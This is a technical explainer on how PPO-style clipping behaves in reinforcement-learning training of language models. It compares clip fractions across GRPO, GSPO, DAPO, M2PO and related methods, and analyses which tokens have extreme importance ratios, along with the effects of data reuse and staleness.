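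A simplified calculation shows how the same policy change can produce such different clip fractions. Suppose the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a typical token's probability has changed by about 2%. The mean log-ratio must then be −0.0002, because the expected ratio is 1 for tokens drawn from the old policy. GRPO's clipping bounds are at least 11 standard deviations away, so it clips essentially no tokens.

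For 8,000-token responses, the average log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.00022, and GSPO's lower edge is 0.0001 below the mean. About 33% of responses fall below the lower edge and 0.4% are above the upper one. If half the responses have a negative advantage and half a positive one, and the advantage is unrelated to the drift, GSPO clips about 17% of them. For 500-token responses, the same assumptions give 35%.

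Real ratios have heavier tails than this, as the GPT-2 figures show, so GRPO clips a few tokens instead of none. Training also pushes ratios in the direction of the advantage, so the 17% is only an illustration. But getting that figure doesn't require any unusual behavior from the policy, and it is close to the measured 15%.

A few tokens can also cause GSPO to clip a whole response. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that if some tokens' log-ratios change by amounts $\delta_t$, the response's ratio is multiplied by $\exp(\frac{1}{T}\sum \delta_t)$, where $T$ is the response length. In a 500-token response, a 14% fall in one token's probability is enough to bring the response's ratio to the lower edge of GSPO's clip range if the other tokens stay the same. If the ratio fell any further and the response had a negative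 advantage, GSPO would remove the gradient of all 500 tokens. GRPO would not clip even the token that changed, because its ratio of 0.86 is inside GRPO's clip range.

### Does GSPO's clip fraction show that GRPO's gradients are noisy?

GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO for the same amount of computation, even though it clipped far more tokens. Zheng and colleagues call this counterintuitive and take it as further evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use data inefficiently. Importance sampling corrects for a difference between two distributions only when it averages over many samples. GRPO has one sampled token at each position, and Zheng and colleagues argue that the resulting noise builds up over long responses. GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight.

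This could be right, but the clip fractions are weak evidence for it. Losing 15% of the tokens doesn't hurt training much. If GSPO dropped responses at random, it would be like training on a batch 15% smaller, which raises the variance of the gradient by about 18%. In fact, GSPO drops responses whose probabilities have already moved in the desired direction, so the model arguably has less left to learn from them. A modest improvement elsewhere in the algorithm could make up for the dropped tokens.

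The comparison also changes the weights, the clipping unit and the width of the range at the same time. Zheng and colleagues report that adjusting the ranges didn't remove the hundredfold gap, but this doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of discarding whole responses.

The model's architecture also affects token ratios. In one 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the experts activated for a given response changed after each gradient update, which made token ratios fluctuate drastically. GRPO trained properly on this model only with Routing Replay, a workaround that reuses the old policy's choice of experts. Dense models don't have this source of noise because they use the whole network for every token.

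In Yang and colleagues' runs on dense models, GSPO clipped an average of more than 11% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and more than 15% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Algorithm | Tokens clipped | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | far fewer than GSPO | 41.6 | 31.3 |
| DAPO | far fewer than GSPO | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| GSPO | over 11% (7B), over 15% (14B) | 43.3 | 33.5 |
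| DCPO | about a tenth of GRPO's share | 45.2 | 39.0 |

GSPO clipped far more than GRPO and scored higher, but this doesn't prove that token-level gradients are noisy. DCPO kept token-level ratios, clipped far less than GRPO, and scored higher than both, so the same reasoning would prove the opposite. Yang and colleagues interpret GSPO's high clip fraction as a sign that it wastes informative tokens.

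DCPO also changes how it computes advantages and averages the loss, so its total score doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. But in a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO with only its clip range replaced by the probability-dependent one beat standard GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. So a token-level algorithm can improve by clipping less. To settle whether GRPO's gradients are noisier than GSPO's, researchers would need to measure this directly, for example by computing both gradients on many independent batches from the same model and comparing their variance.

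### Comparing the reported values

*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes clipping as rarely active on fresh data. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the choice of denominator in the ratio also matters. If the training software computes the old probabilities just before it starts on a batch, the ratio captures only the changes made during that batch. It leaves out any updates made between sampling the text and starting the batch, which alone can give a run on old data a low clip fraction.

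Some algorithms replace PPO's rule with another way of removing tokens, so the shares they remove are not PPO clip fractions. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) trained on stale data with a masking rule called NAV and measured the share of all tokens that the rule removed. Across five models, the average ranged from 0.17% for DeepSeek-7B to 4.03% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 24-fold difference under the same rule. For DeepSeek-7B, the share was close to zero in most updates, with occasional peaks.

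The ranges in the GSPO comparison remain in use. *SAEPO* (November 2026) uses 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and 0.8 to 1.2 for GRPO, and calls the GRPO range standard.

In the table, "updates" means gradient steps per batch of rollouts.

| Source | Model | Algorithm | Clip range | Updates | Reported value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-2 | PPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | Repeated passes over one minibatch | 0.46% to 2.02%, depending on the optimizer | Clipped ratios, first two epochs |
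| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, Llama-7B | PPO | Not given with the figure | 2 | Under 5% | How often the loss is clipped, average per batch |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 0.8 to 1.27 | 4 | About 0.13% | Clipped tokens, average over training |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 4 | About 15% | Tokens in clipped responses, average over training |
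| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | 16 | Rises during training | Tokens that clipping excludes, average over microbatches |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B | GRPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | 16 | Falls during training | Same |
| Yang and colleagues | All four | DAPO | 0.8 to 1.28 | 16 | Rises during training | Same, after discarding groups with identical rewards |
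| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSPO | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 16 | Over 11% | Tokens in clipped responses, average over microbatches |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | GSPO | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 16 | Over 15% | Same |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* | Five models, including DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | μ-GRPO | Own masking rule | Many, on stale data | 0.17% to 4.03% | Tokens that the rule masks, average over training stages |

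## Which tokens have extreme ratios, and why?

Most tokens with extreme importance ratios were unlikely under the old policy that sampled them. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, so a token that was already likely has little room to rise. A gradient step also usually multiplies an unlikely token's probability by much more than a likely one's. Language models seldom sample unlikely tokens, which helps explain why clip fractions are so low.

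### The ceiling on the upper edge

With an upper edge of 1.2, as noted earlier, PPO can't clip a token there if its old probability was above about 0.83. In general, a token with an old probability of $p$ has a ratio of at most $1/p$, so PPO can clip it at the upper edge only if

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}$$

*DAPO*'s $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ of 0.28 lowers the limit to 0.781.

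A token whose old probability is just below the limit can be clipped, but only after a large change in probability. A token at 0.75 has to rise above 0.96 before its ratio exceeds 1.28, whereas a token at 0.01 only has to rise above 0.0128. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a ratio of 10 requires an old probability of 0.1 or less, and a ratio of 100 requires 0.01 or less.

### How far one gradient step moves a token

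A language model turns its logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_a = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability is $1-p$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_b$ with respect to the logit of another token $b$. Consider a simplified model in which training can adjust every logit in a context directly. One step with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$, taken while the ratio is still 1, changes the sampled token's logit by $\eta A(1-p)$ and every other logit by $-\eta A p_b$. Multiplying each change by the matching derivative and adding them up gives the effect on the sampled token:

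$$\Delta \log p \approx \eta A\Big[(1-p)^2 + \sum_{b} p_b^2\Big]$$

The sum runs over the other tokens, and the approximation is accurate for small steps. The importance ratio after the step is the exponential of this change.

If the vocabulary has only two tokens, the other token's probability is $1-p$ and the bracket equals $2(1-p)^2$. This is 1.62 for a sampled token with probability 0.1 and 0.02 for one with probability 0.9, so the unlikely token's log-probability changes 81 times as much.

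The factor of 81 is the product of two factors of nine. The gradient step changes the token's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $2\eta A(1-p)$, which is nine times as large at $p=0.1$ as at $p=0.9$. A small change in log-odds then changes the log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, and $1-p$ is also nine times as large for the unlikely token.

With $\eta A = 0.1$, one step raises the unlikely token's probability from 0.1 to 0.117, a ratio of 1.17, and the likely token's from 0.9 to 0.902, a ratio of 1.002. A second step on the same sample pushes the unlikely token's ratio past 1.28. The likely token's ratio can't exceed 1.11 after any number of steps.

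With a full vocabulary, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. For a sampled token with probability 0.1, the bracket ranges from about 0.81, if many tokens share the rest, to 1.62, if one token has all of it. For a token with probability 0.9, it ranges from 0.01 to 0.02. The bracket is therefore about 40 to 160 times larger for the less likely token.

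### Why real networks follow this only roughly

A real network can't adjust each logit separately, because all tokens share its weights. The Adam optimizer divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the steps are not proportional to the gradients. Its momentum also carries over the direction of gradients from earlier batches.

In single-epoch training, PPO uses each token for only one update, so it computes the token's ratio before training on that token. Any change in the token's probability by then comes from updates on other tokens, such as those in similar passages of other responses. If those updates raise the log-odds of a token at 0.1 and a token at 0.9 by the same small amount, the log-probability of the first still changes nine times as much as that of the second. The other factor of nine came from the token's own gradient, so it doesn't necessarily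 apply here.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same simplified softmax model to derive how clipping affects entropy. They then checked the result on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with AdamW. After one shared update, they made identical copies of the model and optimizer and changed only the clipping rule for the next update. Clipping affected entropy in the predicted directions, which supports the simplified model as a qualitative guide, but the test didn't compare how much the probabilities of likely and unlikely tokens changed.

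Another of their experiments shows that a low probability isn't enough to produce an extreme ratio. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from random weights, using random rewards. This model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so every token it samples is very unlikely. With the usual ε of 0.2, PPO almost never clipped, and they had to reduce ε to 0.02. A very unlikely token's ratio leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2 once its log-odds change by about 0.2, so the random network's logits must have moved less than that. The softmax formula describes how a token's ratio depends on its probability for a given change in the logits, but the size of that change depends on the network.

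### Falling below the lower edge

Even likely tokens can reach the lower edge of the clip range, because any probability can fall by 20%. The table shows how much a token's log-odds must change to reach each edge when the range is 0.8 to 1.28.

| Old probability | Largest possible ratio | Rise in log-odds to reach 1.28 | Fall in log-odds to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
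| 0.10 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | Impossible | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | Impossible | 3.26 |

An unlikely token's ratio can cross either edge about equally easily. A token at 0.99 can reach only the lower edge, and that takes a fall in log-odds 14 times as large as for a token at 0.01. In the two-token model, the likely token's own gradient also changes its log-odds 99 times more slowly at first. Park and colleagues proved that if a token is dominant enough, a single step on it keeps its ratio inside both edges. The required dominance depends on the learning rate and the largest possible advantage. The proof covers only one step, so it doesn't rule out a large fall over many updates.

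A likely token must lose a lot of probability to reach the lower edge. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. It has lost 19 percentage points, but its ratio is 0.808, so PPO doesn't clip it at the usual edge of 0.8. A token at 0.01 reaches that edge after losing 0.2 percentage points.

Token probabilities do sometimes fall sharply. In a run without clipping, Qi and colleagues tracked tokens with negative advantages whose probability had dropped by more than 0.5 since sampling. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition. These tokens must have started with a probability above 0.5 and lost more than half of it, so their ratios were below 0.5 and standard PPO would have clipped them.

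When a token's probability has fallen this far, its update still depends on the sign of its advantage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, consider a token whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, which gives a ratio of 1/9. If the advantage is positive, PPO keeps the token's gradient but multiplies it by 1/9, so the token whose probability most needs restoring gets one of the weakest corrections.

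### How rarely models choose unlikely tokens

In the 7-billion-parameter math model that Yang and colleagues trained, the share of tokens with a probability above 0.9 rose from 95% to 97% by about step 100 and kept rising. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, PPO could clip at most about 3% of tokens at the upper edge around step 100.

Park and colleagues measured concentration by position instead of by sampled token. At each position in a response, they checked whether the most likely next token had a probability of at least 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. The first four rows of the table follow one model during reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The last two rows show larger models on the same problems, before any reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

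| Model | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, step 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| Step 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| Step 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Step 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 80% | 66% | 50% |

The share of positions without a dominant token, using 0.9 as the probability threshold, fell from 22% to 8% during training. In the large Llama model, 34% of positions had no dominant token, nearly four times the share in the large Qwen model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the shares were much closer, at 18% and 15%. Clip fractions from one model family on one dataset may therefore poorly predict those from another.

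The two measurements are related but can differ at the same position. Where one token has a probability of 0.95, one sample in twenty is some other token, with a probability of 0.05 or less. Park and colleagues would always count this position as having a dominant token, while Yang and colleagues would count a token below 0.9 whenever one of the other tokens was sampled.

Because clipping is concentrated among unlikely tokens, those tokens can lose their gradients more often even while the overall clip fraction stays constant. Suppose PPO clips 0.1% of all tokens throughout training, and all the clipped tokens have probabilities below 0.9. If the share of tokens with probabilities below 0.9 falls from 5% to 3%, the fraction of them that PPO clips rises from 2% to 3.3%.

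### The probability and entropy of clipped tokens

Qi and colleagues examined the tokens PPO clipped while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on *DAPO*'s math problems with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28. The clipped tokens typically had a probability below 0.15 under the old policy, and many came from high-entropy positions.

Qi and colleagues then exempted tokens below a chosen probability from clipping, and the tokens that PPO still clipped had higher probabilities. This result is close to automatic, since removing the least likely tokens from a group raises the average probability of the rest. Qi and colleagues take it as confirmation that clipping is biased against unlikely tokens, but the unmodified run is better evidence for that.

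In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng and colleagues analyzed 90 million tokens from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data at least 256 updates old. They collected the tokens between updates 800 and 1,200, when training was stable but had not converged. Average entropy was higher at positions where the ratio was further from 1. They measured this distance as $|r-1|$, which can't exceed 1 for a token whose probability has fallen. Every token with a distance above 1 had more than doubled in probability, so the far end of the comparison doesn't show whether large falls also occur at high-entropy positions.

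*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that adjusts both clipping edges during training, plots token probabilities against importance ratios. Both very high and very low ratios fell mostly on tokens with low probabilities, and these tokens often had high entropy. Part of this pattern would appear in any model, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the plot uses old probabilities, only unlikely tokens can have very high ratios, and if it uses current probabilities, only unlikely tokens can have very low ones.

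Xi and colleagues also say that a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 keeps most low-probability tokens with positive advantages from contributing to training. The plot doesn't show this, because most unlikely tokens may keep their gradients even if every clipped token is unlikely. For example, if 4% of tokens have a probability below 0.15 and PPO clips 0.2% of all tokens, all from this group, it clips one in twenty of the unlikely tokens. The fraction could be much higher on very old data, but showing that would require measuring the clip rate for each range of probabilities.

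Low probability and high entropy are different properties, although Yang and colleagues treat them as the same. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the possible tokens at a position, not just the one the model sampled. A token with a probability of 0.02 could be one of fifty equally likely choices, in which case entropy is high. It could also be an unlikely choice where another token had a probability of 0.98, in which case entropy is low.

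In the softmax formula, an unlikely token moves more when one other token dominates. The bracketed term is about 1.92 when one other token has all the remaining probability, and 0.98 when the other 49 share it equally. From the formula alone, we would expect clipped tokens to tend to come from low-entropy positions, but researchers found the opposite.

The likely explanation is that open positions produce far more unlikely tokens. When fifty tokens are equally likely, every sampled token has a probability of 0.02. At a position where only one token has that probability, it is sampled one time in fifty. Even if the second kind of position were ten times as common, five out of six sampled tokens with a probability of 0.02 would come from the first kind. Updates may also change a model's choices more at open positions, but these measurements don't test that.

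### Are the ratios heavy-tailed?

Informally, a heavy-tailed distribution has far more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same spread. The mathematical definition is narrower and requires the share of values above $x$ to shrink more slowly than any exponential function as $x$ grows. In a power law, for example, this share shrinks in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. Fitting a power-law tail means counting how many ratios exceed each of several thresholds and estimating $\alpha$ from the counts.

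The GPT-2 ratios reported earlier have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, so they are heavy-tailed in the everyday sense, even though they all lie between 0.74 and 1.23.

The plots by Zheng and colleagues and by Xi and colleagues show what kind of token has an extreme ratio. They don't settle whether the ratios follow a power law, because neither gives the share of tokens beyond a threshold. One shows average entropy at each distance from 1, and the other shows individual tokens in a scatter plot. Scatter plots can also make extreme values look more common than they are, because thousands of ordinary points overlap near a ratio of 1 while each outlier is separately visible.

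Two mathematical limits apply to the share of tokens with large ratios. A token's new probability can't exceed 1, so its ratio can be $x$ or more only if its old probability was at most $1/x$. If 1% of tokens had old probabilities of 0.1 or less, for example, at most 1% could have ratios of 10 or more. Ratios also average 1 over fresh samples from the old policy, so the expected share of tokens with a ratio of at least $x$ is at most $1/x$. Neither limit applies to ratios near zero.

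Extreme ratios are hard to detect from averages. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, the ratios averaged over each response were typically about 1.0004. That average could result from nearly every token becoming 0.04% more likely, or from one token in 10,000 having a ratio of 5 while the others stayed the same.

### Does PPO clip the words that matter for reasoning?

According to Qi and colleagues, *DAPO* and the paper on MiniMax-M1, a 2025 reasoning model, both noted that clipping affects important "exploration" or "reasoning" tokens. These tokens start with low probabilities, so their ratios rise quickly when training reinforces them, and PPO then removes their gradients. If this is common, clipping could slow a model's learning of new ways to approach problems. MiniMax-M1's training algorithm, CISPO, keeps the gradients of such tokens.

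To see which tokens PPO clips, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and collected the clipped tokens at step 50. They published the 50 most frequent at each edge. Words that connect or redirect an argument appear on both lists:

| | Upper edge, positive advantage | Lower edge, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning words | Wait, Next, Since, Instead | Wait, However, Thus, Since |
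| Ordinary words | the, in, from, to | the, a, and, of |
| Numbers and symbols | 1, 4, 6, +, = | 0, 1, 2, 3, +, = |

Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that are often critical to solving the problem. The lists support the claim that PPO clips some reasoning words, but they also contain "the", "1", brackets and line breaks. They rank tokens by how many times PPO clipped them and don't include how many times each token occurred, so a very common token can make the list even if PPO clips only a tiny fraction of its occurrences.

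For example, suppose "the" occurs 100,000 times in a batch and PPO clips it 100 times, while "Wait" occurs 1,000 times and PPO clips it 50 times. "The" ranks higher by number of clips, although PPO clips 0.1% of its occurrences, compared with 5% for "Wait". The reverse is also possible, and the published lists are compatible with either.

Even a common word like "the" can be an unlikely token in contexts where the model gives most of the probability to "a", a number or a formula. The upper-edge list also has many capitalized words that usually open a sentence, such as "Let", "We", "Identify" and "If". A sentence can start in many ways, so even an ordinary opening word can have a low probability. This fits the finding that clipped tokens often come from high-entropy positions.

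Some entries may come from only a few problems. The upper-edge list includes "spiral", "vector" and "inconsistency", which are not common in math problems. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, so one problem about a spiral could supply many copies of the word at a single training step. A list collected over many steps would be less sensitive to individual problems.

The evidence so far is consistent with a simple explanation, that PPO clips tokens that were unlikely under the old policy, and reasoning words are sometimes unlikely. To show that reasoning words are especially prone to clipping, researchers would need to compare them with other tokens that had similar probabilities under the old policy. If PPO clips "Wait" and "the" equally often when both start at 0.05, the word itself makes no difference. If it clips "Wait" more often, training must be changing that word's probability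 unusually fast, perhaps because many successful responses use it in similar places.

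## How do data reuse, staleness and the clip range change the statistics?

With one gradient step per batch, the clip fraction is exactly zero. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports this for all 45 of its single-update runs on math problems, along with a KL divergence of zero between the current and old policies. Apart from numerical differences between sampling and training software, ratios differ from 1 only when training takes a second step on the same rollouts or uses rollouts from an older version of the model.

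### How ratios spread within a batch

A batch can supply several steps in two ways. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on the Skywork-OR1 reasoning models, combines them in one formula:

$$N_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{D_R}{D_T} \cdot N_{\text{reuse}}$$

$D_R$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $D_T$ is the number in each minibatch, and $N_{\text{reuse}}$ is the number of epochs. Splitting 64 prompts into four minibatches gives four steps, and so does passing over all 64 four times. But the ratios differ, because from the second epoch on, a token's ratio also includes the effect of updates from its own gradient, which pushed the ratio toward the edge of the clip range.

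As a simple model of how quickly clipping can build up, suppose each update changes the log-ratios of a group of unlikely tokens with positive advantages by independent, normally distributed amounts with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. After $k$ updates, the log-ratios have a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{k}$. These tokens are clipped when their log-ratios exceed 0.18, which corresponds to the upper edge of 1.2.

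| Updates since sampling | Standard deviation of log r | Share of the group above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.13 | 8% |
| 15 | 0.19 | 17% |

Averaged over the batch, the share of tokens clipped is 0.6% with four minibatches and 8.6% with sixteen, so four times as many updates produce about fifteen times as much clipping. If successive updates moved a token's log-ratio in the same direction rather than independently, it would grow in proportion to the number of updates $k$ and reach the edge of the clip range sooner.

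The learning rate should have a similar effect, since a small step changes log-probabilities roughly in proportion to the learning rate. In the model, doubling the standard deviation per update raises the share of ratios above 1.2 after one update from 0.01% to 3.4%. Real ratios have heavier tails, so the clip fraction is less sensitive in practice. The GPT-2 test with different versions of Adam is a rough substitute for a learning-rate experiment, because the versions took steps of different effective sizes. With PyTorch's version, the standard deviation of the ratio was 2.6 times as large as in OpenAI's original code, and the clip fraction was 4.4 times as large.

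Measured clip fractions are low when training uses fresh data and four updates per batch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* reports that GRPO with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 clipped 0.04% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng and colleagues found 0.05% for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.07% for Qwen3-1.7B. The GRPO run in the GSPO comparison also made four updates per batch. It clipped more tokens, about 0.13% on average, despite its wider range, but it used a mixture-of-experts model.

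### More updates per batch, faster entropy change

Extra updates are tempting because they add little time. In Skywork's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps took 116 hours with one update per batch, 114 with two and 118 with four. Generating responses took more than three-quarters of the time in each case.

However, with two or four updates, whether from smaller minibatches or repeated passes, entropy fell to very low values within a few training steps, and test scores stopped improving consistently. With one update, entropy declined gradually and the model learned more slowly but ended with better scores.

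Smaller minibatches also give noisier gradients, so Skywork's developers checked whether the noise caused the early entropy collapse. They ran single-update training on batches of only 32 and 16 prompts, the same amount of data per gradient as in the runs with two and four minibatches. Entropy didn't collapse early, and these runs eventually overtook the multi-update ones. Increasing the batch to 256 prompts while keeping four updates didn't prevent the collapse. These results support the developers' suggestion that the main cause is the use of slightly old data. They plotted entropy and accuracy for these runs but not PPO's clip fraction. The "clip ratio" in their plots is the share of responses cut off at the length limit.

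Changing the clip range can make entropy rise instead of fall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared one, two and four updates per batch under the default range and under Clip-Higher, DAPO's name for raising only the upper limit. More updates made entropy fall faster under the default range and rise faster under Clip-Higher. In exact arithmetic, the range has no effect on the first update, so its effect must come from later ones. More updates also increased the reward on the training problems, but test performance improved much less, and the average share of test problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

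*RLEP* (2025) found a similar trade-off between early speed and final accuracy. Its original setup divided 512 samples into 16 minibatches of 32. Doubling the minibatch size, which halved the number of updates, made training more stable. The model learned faster at first with the smaller minibatches but reached higher accuracy with the larger ones. *RLEP* suggests that minibatch size matters because it affects the proportion of samples that PPO clips. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate clipping, because changing the minibatch size also changes gradient noise and the number of optimizer steps.

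The largest collection of runs comes from *Unlocking the Critic*, which counted a run as failed if entropy fell below 0.35 times its starting value or rose above 1.8 times that value. Of 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 single-update runs. The groups also differed in starting model, response length, reward and upper clip edge. The upper edge alone can't explain the failures, because all eight multi-update runs with a symmetric ε of 0.2 failed. But 25 of the single-update runs used batches of 1,024 rollouts, and none of those failed, so larger batches could explain part of the difference.

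### Training on data 256 updates old

The experiments so far used rollouts that were at most a few updates old. To study much older data, Zheng and colleagues designed "stale-k" training, in which the model trains on responses it generated $k$ updates earlier. Each training step makes four updates, so staleness runs from 0 to 3 updates at $k=0$ and from 256 to 259 at $k=256$. For the first $k$ updates, no version of the model is old enough, so the original model generates the responses, with different training data each time.

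The ratio's denominator is the probability under the model that generated the response, so the ratio includes all of the change in probability since then. The table gives averages over all of training. GRPO's clip range was 0.8 to 1.2.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, staleness 256 | M2PO, staleness 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.07% clipped | 0.66% clipped | 0.02% masked |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.05% clipped | 1.22% clipped | 0.06% masked |

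Stale data increased GRPO's clip fraction 9-fold in the smaller model and 24-fold in the larger one, while average staleness grew about 170-fold, from 1.5 updates to 257.5. The clip fraction grew less partly because tokens with probability near 1 can't reach the upper edge of the clip range, however old the data is. The model may also have learned less from stale data and so changed less. The larger model's average score on eight math benchmarks was 51.6 with fresh data and 47.0 with stale data.

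Zheng and colleagues blame clipping for much of this loss, partly because a run without it did better on the same stale data before collapsing. Their alternative, M2PO, masks only the tokens with the most extreme ratios. It considers tokens whose ratios have moved in the direction training was pushing them, above 1 for a positive advantage or below 1 for a negative one. If the average of $(\log r)^2$ over these tokens exceeds 0.04, M2PO masks the token with the largest value and recalculates the average, repeating until it no longer exceeds the limit.

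The limit applies to the group as a whole, so individual ratios can be large. Suppose 990 of 1,000 selected tokens have a log-ratio of 0.05 and ten have a log-ratio of 2, which is a ratio of 7.4. The average squared log-ratio is 0.0425. Masking one of the ten lowers it to 0.0385, which is within the limit, so M2PO leaves the other nine unmasked, while PPO would clip all ten.

The 0.06% in the table is therefore the share of tokens that M2PO masked in its own run, and it shows that M2PO rarely had to mask a token to stay within its limit. It is not a later value for GRPO, and it doesn't show that the policy moved less than in the GRPO run with 1.22% clipping. M2PO learned well from the stale data, with an average score of 52.6 on the larger model, slightly above GRPO's score with fresh data.

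### When the model changes in the middle of a response

A single staleness value doesn't always describe a whole response. In asynchronous systems, some processors generate responses while others train the model, and new weights can arrive before a long response is finished. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the staleness of such a response into two parts: the updates between its first and last tokens, and the updates between its last token and training.

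One study of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model doing multi-step search tasks found that entropy and the size of the log-ratios both jumped where new weights took over partway through a response. It suggests that the new weights are less certain how to continue text the old weights generated. Across most positions, the average squared log-ratio grew roughly in proportion to entropy, so a position with four times the entropy had log-ratios about twice as large. A fixed clip range is therefore effectively narrower at high-entropy positions.

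On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, ordinary GRPO scored 38.6 with synchronous training and 28.9 with asynchronous training. A rule that lets the permitted log-ratio grow with entropy raised the asynchronous score to 37.3. Zhao and colleagues interpret the large ratios at high-entropy positions as useful exploration, and the improvement supports keeping at least some of them. But the rule also removes large ratios at low-entropy positions, and the scores alone don't show which change helped more.

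### Falling ratios before a collapse

Xi and colleagues trained with GRPO at several levels of staleness. As staleness increased, GRPO clipped more tokens, entropy fell faster and training became less stable, with a sudden collapse in some cases. Their explanation for the link between clipping and entropy starts from an approximation for the change in entropy after an update:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \cdot \text{Cov}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),\ A_t M_t\big)$$

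Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M_t$ is zero for clipped tokens. Raising the probability of an unlikely token spreads out the distribution, which increases entropy. Clipping at the upper edge mostly blocks these updates, so updates that make the model more certain have more influence. This could explain why clipping and entropy loss increase together, but staleness also changes the remaining gradients, so the runs don't show how much of the entropy loss comes from clipping.

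*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* investigated what happens just before a collapse. It generated a large set of rollouts and trained on it for 1,024 updates before sampling the next one, so staleness rose from 0 to 1,023 within each set. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO clipped a growing share of tokens, and accuracy leveled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned much faster at first and then collapsed. Because a ratio can't be negative, PPO with a lower edge of zero never clips a token with a negative advantage, so training can keep lowering the probability of tokens from bad responses long after they have become rare.

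In the runs that collapsed, the average importance ratio of tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply before the collapse, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. The average over all tokens could easily fail to show this drop, because rising ratios on tokens with positive advantages can offset it.

The tokens with the lowest ratios were a warning sign of collapse but not its main cause. Masking only negative-advantage tokens with ratios below 0.0001 did not prevent the collapse, but masking the other tokens after the first such token in the same response kept training stable.

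GRPO weights each token only by its own ratio. Suppose the current model is 10,000 times less likely than the old one to choose a particular token. It is then also far less likely to reach the rest of that response, unless earlier tokens have become much more likely. But if the next token has a ratio of 0.9, GRPO still trains on it at almost full strength. Clipping doesn't correct this, because it is also applied to each token separately.

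The proposed algorithm, μ-GRPO, masks every token in a negative-advantage response if any token's importance ratio falls below 0.0001. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it masked 15% of tokens during the first 1,024 updates and less than 0.4% in each later stage. μ-GRPO's average benchmark score was 48.0, compared with 41.8 for GRPO on equally old data and 47.3 for GRPO with four updates per batch.

### Why DAPO raised only the upper edge

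*DAPO* points out that with an upper edge of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 0.9 can rise freely. In *DAPO*'s training, tokens clipped at the upper edge had an average probability below 0.2. The paper concludes that the upper edge was limiting increases in the probability of unlikely tokens needed for exploration, and raises the edge to 1.28.

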